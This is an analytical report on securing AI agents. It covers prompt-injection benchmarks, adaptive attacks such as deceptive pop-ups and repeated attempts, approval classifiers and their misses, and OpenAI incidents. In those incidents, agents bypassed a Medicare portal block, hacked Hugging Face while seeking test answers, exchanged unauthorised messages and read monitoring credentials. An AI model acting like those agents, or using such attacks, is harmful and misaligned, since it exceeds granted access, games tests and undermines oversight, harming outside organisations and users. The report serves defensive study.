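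The study shows that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is poor evidence of security, but it does not show that all training fails. In image recognition, training made models robust when developers generated new attacks during training, though only against the kinds of attack they generated. OpenAI's and Google's training against automated attackers is closer to this method than StruQ's is. The study also does not test systems such as CaMeL or Progent, since all twelve defences it covers work on the model, its input or its output.

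### Pop-ups that look harmless

Agents that use a web browser also respond to what appears on the screen. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary sign-in request, security check or permission notice, but its button led to the attacker's page or started a download. The button's address appeared only in the page's code, so defences could not detect it from a screenshot.

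The tests covered agents that see only screenshots and agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack succeeded if the agent typed something into the false sign-in page, granted the permission or downloaded the file before the defence intervened. An automated attacker could try up to ten versions of each pop-up, using feedback from the defence. Its average success rate across the defences was about 92% with either kind of agent.

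The average is weaker evidence about adaptive attackers than it seems, because the original pop-ups already succeeded in 92% of runs with undefended screenshot agents and 89% with undefended agents that received the list of buttons. Most of the defences barely reduced these figures even before the attacker adapted. Adaptation had the clearest effect on SnapGuard, which analyses the screenshot. When SnapGuard defended agents that received the list of buttons, the original pop-ups succeeded in 15.9% of runs and the adapted ones in 80.6%.

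Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. It then stopped every attack on those pages, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for screenshot agents and 76.7% for other agents, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general. They don't report testing the retrained detector against an attacker who adapts to it.

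The agents used open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may perform differently. The results still show why a defence should check what an action will do as well as how the page looks. For example, a browser could compare the button's address with a list of approved sites before opening it, and rewording the pop-up would not affect that check. The study did not test such a rule.

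### What repeated attempts reveal

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security company Gray Swan's benchmark results for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99% within a hundred. The measured figures are lower, especially at a hundred attempts, so the attempts did not all have the same independent chance of success, and attacks kept failing in some cases.

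A simple model reproduces the pattern. Suppose the attacks can succeed in only a share *s* of cases, with a chance *r* on each attempt, and never succeed in the rest. The expected success rate within *k* attempts is then

*s* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*].

With *s* = 63% and *r* = 7.5%, the model predicts success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly as measured. A thousand attempts or a different kind of attack might still succeed in the remaining 37% of cases, and other models could fit these three numbers equally well. If some tasks are much more vulnerable than others, the team should measure each task separately, because an average would hide the differences, and restrict the agent's tools on the most vulnerable ones.

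The calculation also gives the shop a reason to limit attempts. If the shop suspends an account after three suspicious tickets, an attacker with one account cannot make a hundred attempts. This limit works only if the shop notices the failed attempts, and an attacker willing to rob any shop can spread the attempts over a hundred shops.

### The newest models

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results come from a different Gray Swan test than those for Opus 4.5, so they do not measure the improvement between the two Opus models exactly.

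How an agent works matters as much as which model it uses. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and rose to 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

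Safeguards helped far more in a browser test of the later Opus 4.8, where VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate of individual attempts from 31.5% to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, by the 3/*n* bound for clean tests.

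Companies' own tests can also rank models differently from outside tests. In OpenAI's tests, instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On the Gray Swan test, however, Sol was the most robust of the GPT-5.6 versions. A buyer comparing models should ask which attacks each company used, how many attempts it allowed and whether safeguards were on.

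Li, Wen and colleagues provide some evidence from outside the laboratories. They wrote adaptive attacks by hand for three undefended models from 2025, and the attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. They acknowledge that these attacks were probably weak for such models. Still, the results support the laboratories' claim that training has made injection much harder since 2024, though nobody can say how often a well-funded attacker would succeed.

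### What outside enforcement costs when the task is predictable

CaMeL prevents attacks on the plan by design, but it reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Narisetty and colleagues cite its results on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. It used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output. Because it also completed fewer tasks, it used about 3.1 times as much input per completed task.

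Progent reports an even better balance. In its main test with GPT-4o, it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without a noticeable loss of completed tasks. On ASB, a second benchmark, it cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools with names and descriptions so close to those of legitimate tools that the model writing the policy could not tell them apart.

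They also combined Progent with models that already resist injection. Adding Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta SecAlign. Rules outside the model stopped more than nine-tenths of the fixed attacks that the models' training had not stopped. This is good evidence for using both defences, at least on tasks like AgentDojo's.

Shi, He and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, including texts written to make the policy-writing model grant more permissions. Attack success rose only slightly, even with automatic approval. But developers have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for ways to break their own system, so an independent test is stronger evidence.

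### Repeating the Progent test on a small model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that ran both the agent and the policy writer. They used three of AgentDojo's four settings, with eight user tasks in each, and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack disguised the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already approved, so the policy writer would allow it.

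| Setting | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: Progent | Attacks: Progent, adaptive | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent stopped most attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But in runs with an attack in progress, the agent completed far fewer tasks with Progent than without it. It also needed about 15 times as many queries to the model, because Progent used the model to write and update its policies.

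The loss of completed tasks did not depend on the risk of attack. In banking, Progent stopped nine out of ten attacks that succeeded without it, without reducing the number of completed tasks. In the office setting, it halved the number of completed tasks, although no attack had succeeded against the undefended agent. Most of the office tasks only required reading and summarising, and the small model did not follow the planted instructions. A company could avoid much of this loss by applying strict policies only to runs in which the agent can send, pay or delete.

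The result is encouraging for Progent, but the test was weak. Narisetty and colleagues used only one kind of adaptive attack, and they suspect that its polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey it. Results varied little across the three repetitions, but these used the same tasks, so they don't show that other tasks would give similar results. The drop in completed tasks may also come largely from poor policies written by the small model, whereas GPT-4o wrote the policies in the original test. The researchers state these limits openly, but they work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

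They also did not try an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as a ticket that obtains an undeserved refund below the limit.

### When the agent has to change its plan

AgentDojo favours systems that plan in advance, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks that all require the agent to change its plan. The tasks involve shopping, software projects and everyday errands. They take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has to choose among more tools. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a bank's message asking the agent to fetch a one-time password from the user's e-mail.

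The table gives their results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model. DRIFT is another system that plans in advance, but it can relax its restrictions during the run.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Protect AI filter | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
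| PromptGuard 2 filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the models, because it had to write the plan before it could learn what the task required. Progent completed between 3% and 25% of tasks with three other models. It struggled to assign the right permissions among so many tools, and its errors accumulated until it blocked almost every useful call. Protect AI's filter treated nearly every helpful instruction as an attack. The PromptGuard 2 filter let most of these instructions through, but when it detected an attack, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed.

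Meta SecAlign kept the best balance between security and task completion, which supports the case for training. But this test used fixed attacks, and when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack, they broke Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases. On AgentDyn, an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better still, completing 70.7% of tasks under the standard attack, which succeeded in 0.9% of cases.

Defenders of outside enforcement can reasonably object to the choice of tasks. Every task requires what CaMeL is designed to forbid, so its score of zero follows from the test's design and is weak evidence of how it would perform on an ordinary workload. Some of the "helpful" instructions would also worry a security engineer. In one, a friend e-mails her username and password and asks the agent to buy a light bulb through her account. An agent that refuses fails the task, although many companies would want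 it to refuse.

AgentDojo and AgentDyn are therefore best read as opposite ends of a range. The shop's agent is closer to AgentDojo, since most tickets need the same few steps and staff can handle the exceptions. A personal assistant that has to follow whatever it finds on a website is closer to AgentDyn, and nobody has yet shown that such an assistant can do most of its work under strict outside rules.

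### How much protection is worth buying

When Google scanned the web for planted instructions in April 2026, it found mostly crude attempts, but the malicious category had grown by 32% in three months. At that pace it would triple in a year, though one three-month interval is not enough to establish a trend. A web scan also does not cover e-mails, support tickets and private documents, where an attacker with a particular target is more likely to plant instructions.

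Tests with fixed attacks are a reasonable guide to how a defence will handle these crude attempts, and recent models stop nearly all of them. The adaptive tests better predict how it will handle a patient attacker with a valuable target. A company therefore has to judge which kind of attacker it faces and how much damage a successful attack would do.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this judgement. Let *h* be the share of hostile tickets, *p*₀ and *p*₁ the attack success rates without and with outside enforcement, and *L* the loss from one successful attack. Enforcement also makes the agent fail an additional share *u* of tickets, each of which costs *c* for a person to handle. Ignoring the cost of extra model queries, enforcement pays for itself if

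*h* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *u* × *c*.

Suppose one ticket in 10,000 is hostile, and enforcement stops every attack but makes the agent fail an additional 7% of tickets, as CaMeL did on AgentDojo. If each failure costs $5 of staff time, enforcement costs 35 cents per ticket. If 2% of hostile tickets would have succeeded against the model alone, enforcement is worth the cost only if a successful attack costs more than $175,000. If a determined attacker would have succeeded 90% of the time, the threshold falls to about $3,900.

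The result also depends on which rule is enforced. Checking that an e-mail goes to the customer who filed the ticket interferes with very few honest tickets. If the check makes the agent fail one ticket in a thousand, it costs half a cent per ticket. Assuming it stops the same attacks, it is worth having even against the weaker attacker once a successful attack costs more than 2,500 dollars. Limits on recipients, refunds and database access are therefore easy to justify for almost any agent. Making the agent plan everything in advance is much harder to justify, unless the work is predictable or a single successful attack would be disastrous. Reducing the data the agent can reach lowers *L*, which weakens the case for expensive enforcement.

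### An experiment that could decide between them

No study has yet compared the best models trained to resist attacks with the best rules enforced outside the model, under equally strong attacks. Narisetty and colleagues propose part of such a test, in which attackers would know the defence and optimise against it. Researchers would record attack success, completed tasks, requests for the user's approval and added cost.

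A decisive test would give one current model the same tasks under four conditions: alone, with its developer's safeguards, with a few simple limits on its tools, and with full enforcement by a system such as CaMeL or Progent. Half the tasks should follow a predictable plan and half should require the agent to change its plan, with results reported separately for each half. Independent attackers, both human and automated, should have the same time and budget for each condition and be paid for each success. They should also be free to misuse actions the agent is permitted to take, since existing tests of enforcement outside the model mostly omit such attacks.

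Tests need large samples because the best defences now differ by only a percentage point or two. Researchers need about 2,300 independent attempts for each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an attack success rate of 1% from one of 2% at the usual 5% significance level. They should also report the success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts, and the damage each success caused, because a stolen customer table does more harm than an undeserved eight-dollar refund.

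If the failure rate of the model with its developer's safeguards stayed below 1% after a hundred attempts, most companies could do without full enforcement and keep only the simple limits. If its failures climbed as they did for Opus 4.5, while agents under full enforcement lost only small sums, companies would have good reason to use full enforcement wherever an agent handles money or private records, even though it would complete fewer tasks. If attackers did equally well against full enforcement by misusing permitted actions, neither training nor fixed rules would be enough, and someone would have to judge the risky actions one by one.

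## Should a person or a classifier approve risky actions?

A fixed rule can stop a 60-dollar refund, but it can't settle whether an unhappy customer should get a voucher as well as the shipping fee back. A person or a classifier has to judge such a case before the agent acts. Anthropic and OpenAI now use classifiers in their programming agents. Most of the evidence comes from these agents, whose users may face dozens of approval requests a day.

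### What a person knows

The person who gave the task knows what it was meant to include. When Ana types "deal with ticket 4417", she knows whether she would agree to a voucher. She can also open the ticket, check the courier's website or ask a colleague. If she approves the action, the company has someone who can explain the decision to a customer or an auditor, and she has a reason to be careful.

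Anthropic accepts part of this case in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says its classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### What people do with approval requests

Most people soon stop reading approval requests carefully because so many of them are harmless. This is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are safe and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are stronger evidence. About 62% of users have either turned the requests off at some point or told the program not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive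 sessions start with the requests off.

Approval requests are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

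Developers who carefully review an agent's code are not necessarily careful when they approve its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample was not representative.

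An experiment on everyday tasks is closer to the shop's situation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In a second group, a model allowed eight safe actions by itself and passed the other ten to the user. It correctly passed on all seven actions that overreached, but users approved 46% of them.

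A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mainly because they chose "ask me" for four-fifths of their rules and then approved the actions when asked. They probably did want some of these actions. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Participants also had little to lose, because the money and messages were imaginary.

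### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier. Anthropic's *permission modes* sets out the order of its checks. The user's own rules come first and can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. The program suspends rules so broad that they would let any code run, such as one that permits every Python command. Next, it allows read-only actions, and edits to files in the project folder, apart from some protected files. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to most outside tools and tasks for other agents go to the classifier.

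The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first outputs a single token meaning "block" or "allow", under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage is rarely needed.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's text. In the shop, such a classifier would receive Ana's request and a call to e-mail customer records to an outside address, and it could block the call without reading the hostile ticket. But it could not tell whether Maria's parcel was late, because that information is in a tool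 result. Claude Code lets developers attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read, and the shop could use a similar note to supply the courier's delivery date.

The design relies on the user's messages being genuine. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction for the call was placed in the user's message. The shop must therefore keep ticket text and compaction summaries out of Ana's messages.

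When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. If nobody was present, the original design ended the run. The current version refuses the action but lets the agent continue, so an agent misled by an attacker can keep trying variations of the blocked action overnight.

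### The published error rates

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions. A false alarm is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a miss is a dangerous one that it allows.

| Test set | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
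| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The false-alarm rate comes from a large sample, but the 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

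In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A person who remembers what they meant would have an advantage here, if they read the approval request.

### The test with 1,053 people

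In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of human testers and the auto mode classifier. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

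The gap is too large to dismiss, but the conditions favoured the classifier. Anthropic was testing a product it sells. The testers worked in a prepared environment, where deleting a database would not have harmed them, and people protecting their own projects may read more carefully. Each tester saw one command whose danger was plain from its text, the easiest kind for a classifier to recognise. The study shows that people miss obvious dangers when clicking through requests. It provides much less evidence about actions that are dangerous only because the user did not want them.

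Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, the agent took a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic's prompt-injection results provide little evidence of how well the classifier works. None of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but the success rate against the same generation of models was only 0.09% without it. In the same tests, OpenAI's equivalent reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

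### Why an independent test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. Across all 128 requests, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected something outside the user's authority, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%).

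Fifty-one of the misses were file edits. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored data, it edited the file that listed the data, and the program never sent that edit to the classifier. The same gap exists wherever a project folder contains files that control a live system. Anthropic's 52 cases were overreach noticed in real work, whereas this test pushed agents towards these unchecked edits.

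Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier allowed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%). The requests placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the classifier could not see the tool results that showed who owned each job. Ji and colleagues say their rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads are so different.

The study's 81% is not a general failure rate either. One task, deleting stored files, produced two-thirds of the misses, and the study ran each request only once, with a single model. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. No people judged the same actions in the study, so it does not show that manual approval would have done better.

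The request "Deal with ticket 4417" is about as vague as many in the stress test. A classifier would probably protect the shop well against a mass e-mail of customer records but poorly against an unwanted voucher. Asking Ana to approve every voucher, refund and e-mail would help only as long as she kept reading the approval requests.

### Asking fewer and better questions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because routine requests leave the reviewer with too little attention for the dangerous one. Suppose the shop handles 400 tickets a day, each with a refund and an e-mail. Staff who spend 20 seconds on each of the 800 requests take almost four and a half hours and barely read any of them. If rules and a classifier decide 95% of the requests, staff can spend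 two minutes on each of the remaining 40 and finish in 80 minutes.

Asking people for fewer approvals doesn't guarantee better decisions, as Yan's second group showed. What they are asked to approve also matters. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. A rejected plan isn't always dangerous, since the user may prefer another approach, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans. Plans also let users check for the kinds of mistakes they are good at catching. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers said they stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%), while only 34% named a risky command.

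The support agent could read ticket 4417 and then present Ana with one plan to refund eight dollars for order A-7731 and send Maria the standard apology. The program should show the delivery date from the courier's record next to the plan, because the agent's explanation may repeat a lie from the ticket. Ana would make one decision about the whole case. A policy like Progent's could then restrict the agent to the approved amount and recipient.

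A second approver helps only by catching what the first one misses. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. A colleague who opens the ticket and the customer's record would add more than another person clicking through the same requests. Each of these checks takes a few minutes, which is practical for the shop's large refunds.

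Making an action reversible lowers the cost of a wrong decision, whoever makes it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval requests show whether the user can undo the action. The shop could then divide the work like this:

| Proposed action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Refund of the shipping fee, with the delay confirmed by the courier | The program allows it, and the payment company holds the money until evening |
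| Refund where the complaint and the courier's record disagree | A staff member, who sees both |
| Standard e-mail to the customer on the ticket | The program sends it |
| E-mail in the agent's own words | The classifier, which passes doubtful drafts to staff |
| Voucher or replacement parcel | A staff member, as part of the plan |
| E-mail to any other address | Nobody; the program blocks it |

### A trial in real workplaces

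A convincing test would take place in companies that don't sell the agent. Researchers would randomly assign similar work to four arrangements: a person approves every action, a classifier decides alone, a classifier passes doubtful actions to a person, or a person approves the plan. Independent graders who didn't know whether a person or a classifier had made each decision would then judge which actions caused harm and which refusals blocked legitimate work.

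Serious harm is rare, so the trial would have to be large. If harm occurs in one session in 1,000 under one arrangement and one in 2,000 under another, researchers need about 47,000 sessions of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could learn faster by inserting fake approval requests into people's ordinary work, as Anthropic's vendor did, so that approving one does no harm. Some requests should describe plainly destructive actions, and others should describe actions that are dangerous only because they exceed what the user asked for. The classifier would judge the same requests.

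The number of requests each person reviews per day should vary too. If people who see ten a day catch most of the ambiguous ones, companies should use classifiers to handle routine requests and leave the ambiguous ones to staff. If people still miss six in seven, as in Anthropic's study, their approval records who signed off on an action but provides very little protection.

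## Do records catch failures in time, and what do they expose?

When neither a rule nor a reviewer stops a harmful action, the company has to find it in its records. Practitioners who favour monitoring want the fullest possible records, while privacy specialists object that every stored conversation can leak. Three incidents at OpenAI in 2026 provide evidence for both sides, because OpenAI had kept detailed records of its agents and later published much of what it found in them. All three involved agents in its research environment, not ones customers were using.

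| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 or 12 August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face breach | Mainly 11–13 July, with warning signs from May | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Hugging Face found it first |
| 53 user images | Before OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August | OpenAI, on an unpublished date | Public notice on 25 September, no individual notices |

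### Twelve weeks at the Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance, has a Medicare statistics website for researchers. OpenAI was training and testing an internal model on research questions, including one about public spending on medicines. When the website blocked access to some information, the model, working as an agent, got around the block, ran commands and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

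According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, documents tabled in the Australian parliament put the access at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California). The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, dates the discovery to 11 August. The documents do not support the newsletter AI Central's claim that OpenAI detected the activity three months before it told the government. Three months is roughly the time since the access itself.

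OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia on 10 September at a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They saw the message almost 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the access to the e-mail, while the Australian timestamps give 83. OpenAI took about 54 of those days to notice the access and the other 29 to tell the agency.

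More complete records would probably not have shortened either period. The record of the run already existed, but OpenAI found it only after the Hugging Face breach prompted a search through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

The records let OpenAI reconstruct much of what the agent had done, but its first account missed that the model had retrieved credentials. The September e-mail reported no evidence that the model had accessed any. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the items retrieved, according to the version in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The omission matters because an agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them.

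The account of what happened at three other Australian websites also changed. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agents' contact with these sites as "entirely normal" and said the agents had accessed only public information. OpenAI later said that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that a crime-statistics site in New South Wales had returned internal configuration and logs. A company that finds an incident in old records should therefore label its first findings as provisional and send the affected organisation the evidence behind them.

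### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team observed agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. When the security team opened an incident on 5 July, after an outage, its leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

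Hugging Face noticed the attack first, without access to any of OpenAI's records, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

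OpenAI dates the agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May, 55 days before it made the link. The delay was almost the same in the Medicare case, but that was because nobody had looked at the run, whereas here several people had each seen part of the problem. A company with one support agent can make the same mistake if refund complaints go to one team and security alerts to another.

Once investigators knew what to look for, the records were very useful. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days. OpenAI also had the agents' messages and written reasoning, which helped explain the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test and searching for its answers. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. One agent wrote that the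 attack was "arguably unauthorized" but still considered continuing.

This is strong evidence for keeping text as well as events. A list of connections and commands would have shown the break-in but would have helped OpenAI much less in deciding how to change its training and tests. However, OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitor before searching the old runs, so the monitor's success in that search is weak evidence of what it would have caught in June.

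Records can also become a target. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. The shop should therefore let its agent add to the log but not read, change or delete existing entries.

The setting was far from a customer deployment, since OpenAI was testing an internal model's ability to attack software, with reduced safeguards. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) claims that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. That may be right, but OpenAI was judging its own product after the event.

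### A quick alarm and a slow stop

OpenAI then began to watch its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September another agent in training reached an outside service without permission. Mediafax reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop until about two and a half hours had passed.

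Fifteen minutes is a great improvement on 54 days, but it comes from a single case that the monitor caught. OpenAI found earlier cases that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. It had also misread some alerts, concluding that an agent had not reached the outside service because the agent had not found its answer.

The shop could lose more money between the alarm and the stop than before the alarm. A run of the support agent takes about 14 seconds. If a fault caused the agent to pay an unjustified 50-dollar refund on every run, it could pay out about 3,200 dollars in 15 minutes and 32,000 dollars in two and a half hours. A program that suspends refunds as soon as the alarm goes off would prevent most of the larger loss, and the reviewer could resume refunds if the alarm proved false.

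### The 53 images that OpenAI could not trace

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its research agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies had removed most of the images by then. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error* reports that the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and that the company had first run the data through a privacy filter. The filtering is meant to remove metadata, names and other contact information, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*.

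As intended, the filter prevented anyone who found an image from reading the user's name in its metadata. But OpenAI could not notify the users because, it said, its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from "reassociating" the images with the people who had provided them (PetaPixel, *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users*, 2026).

That wording combines two obstacles. If OpenAI had destroyed every link between image and account, it could not look up the accounts. If links remained but the policy forbade using them, the company could write a narrow exception for notifying people after a leak. OpenAI's published explanation does not show how much each contributed.

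Removing names also protects people less well in images than in tables, because a photograph can still show a face, a house number or a letter with an address. A neighbour might recognise someone whom OpenAI could not identify from its records. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed identifiable people, so the harm could range from trivial to serious.

To be able to notify people, a company could give each item a random number and keep the table that connects numbers to accounts in a separate, encrypted store. Two people from different departments would have to approve each use of the table, and the rules would permit its use only after a leak. However, the images would no longer be anonymous to the company. An attacker who stole both stores could identify every user, and a court might order the company to open the table.

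Without such a table, the company could instead let users check whether one of their own images was leaked. It would do this by computing a fingerprint of the image on the user's device and comparing it with a list of the leaked images' fingerprints. The fingerprint would have to tolerate small changes, because removing metadata alters the file. This would inform only users who heard about the leak and chose to check.

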